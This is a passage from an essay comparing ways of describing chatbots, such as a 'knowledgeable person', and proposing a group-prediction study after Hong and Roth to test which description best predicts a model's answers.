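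| Knowledgeable person | Clear requests get better answers | Someone who can do the hard question can do the easy one |

Each of these verdicts rests on a few cases, and different cases could make any of the descriptions look better or worse. A fairer comparison would follow Hong and Roth's method. Each group of people would get a different description, one group would get none, and all of them would predict a model's answers to the same new questions. Meanwhile, a person who has to choose one description could start from the mistake she most needs to avoid. Someone checking legal references needs to remember that fluent text can be false, while a parent worried about how a chatbot talks to a child will learn more from thinking about the role it has been given.
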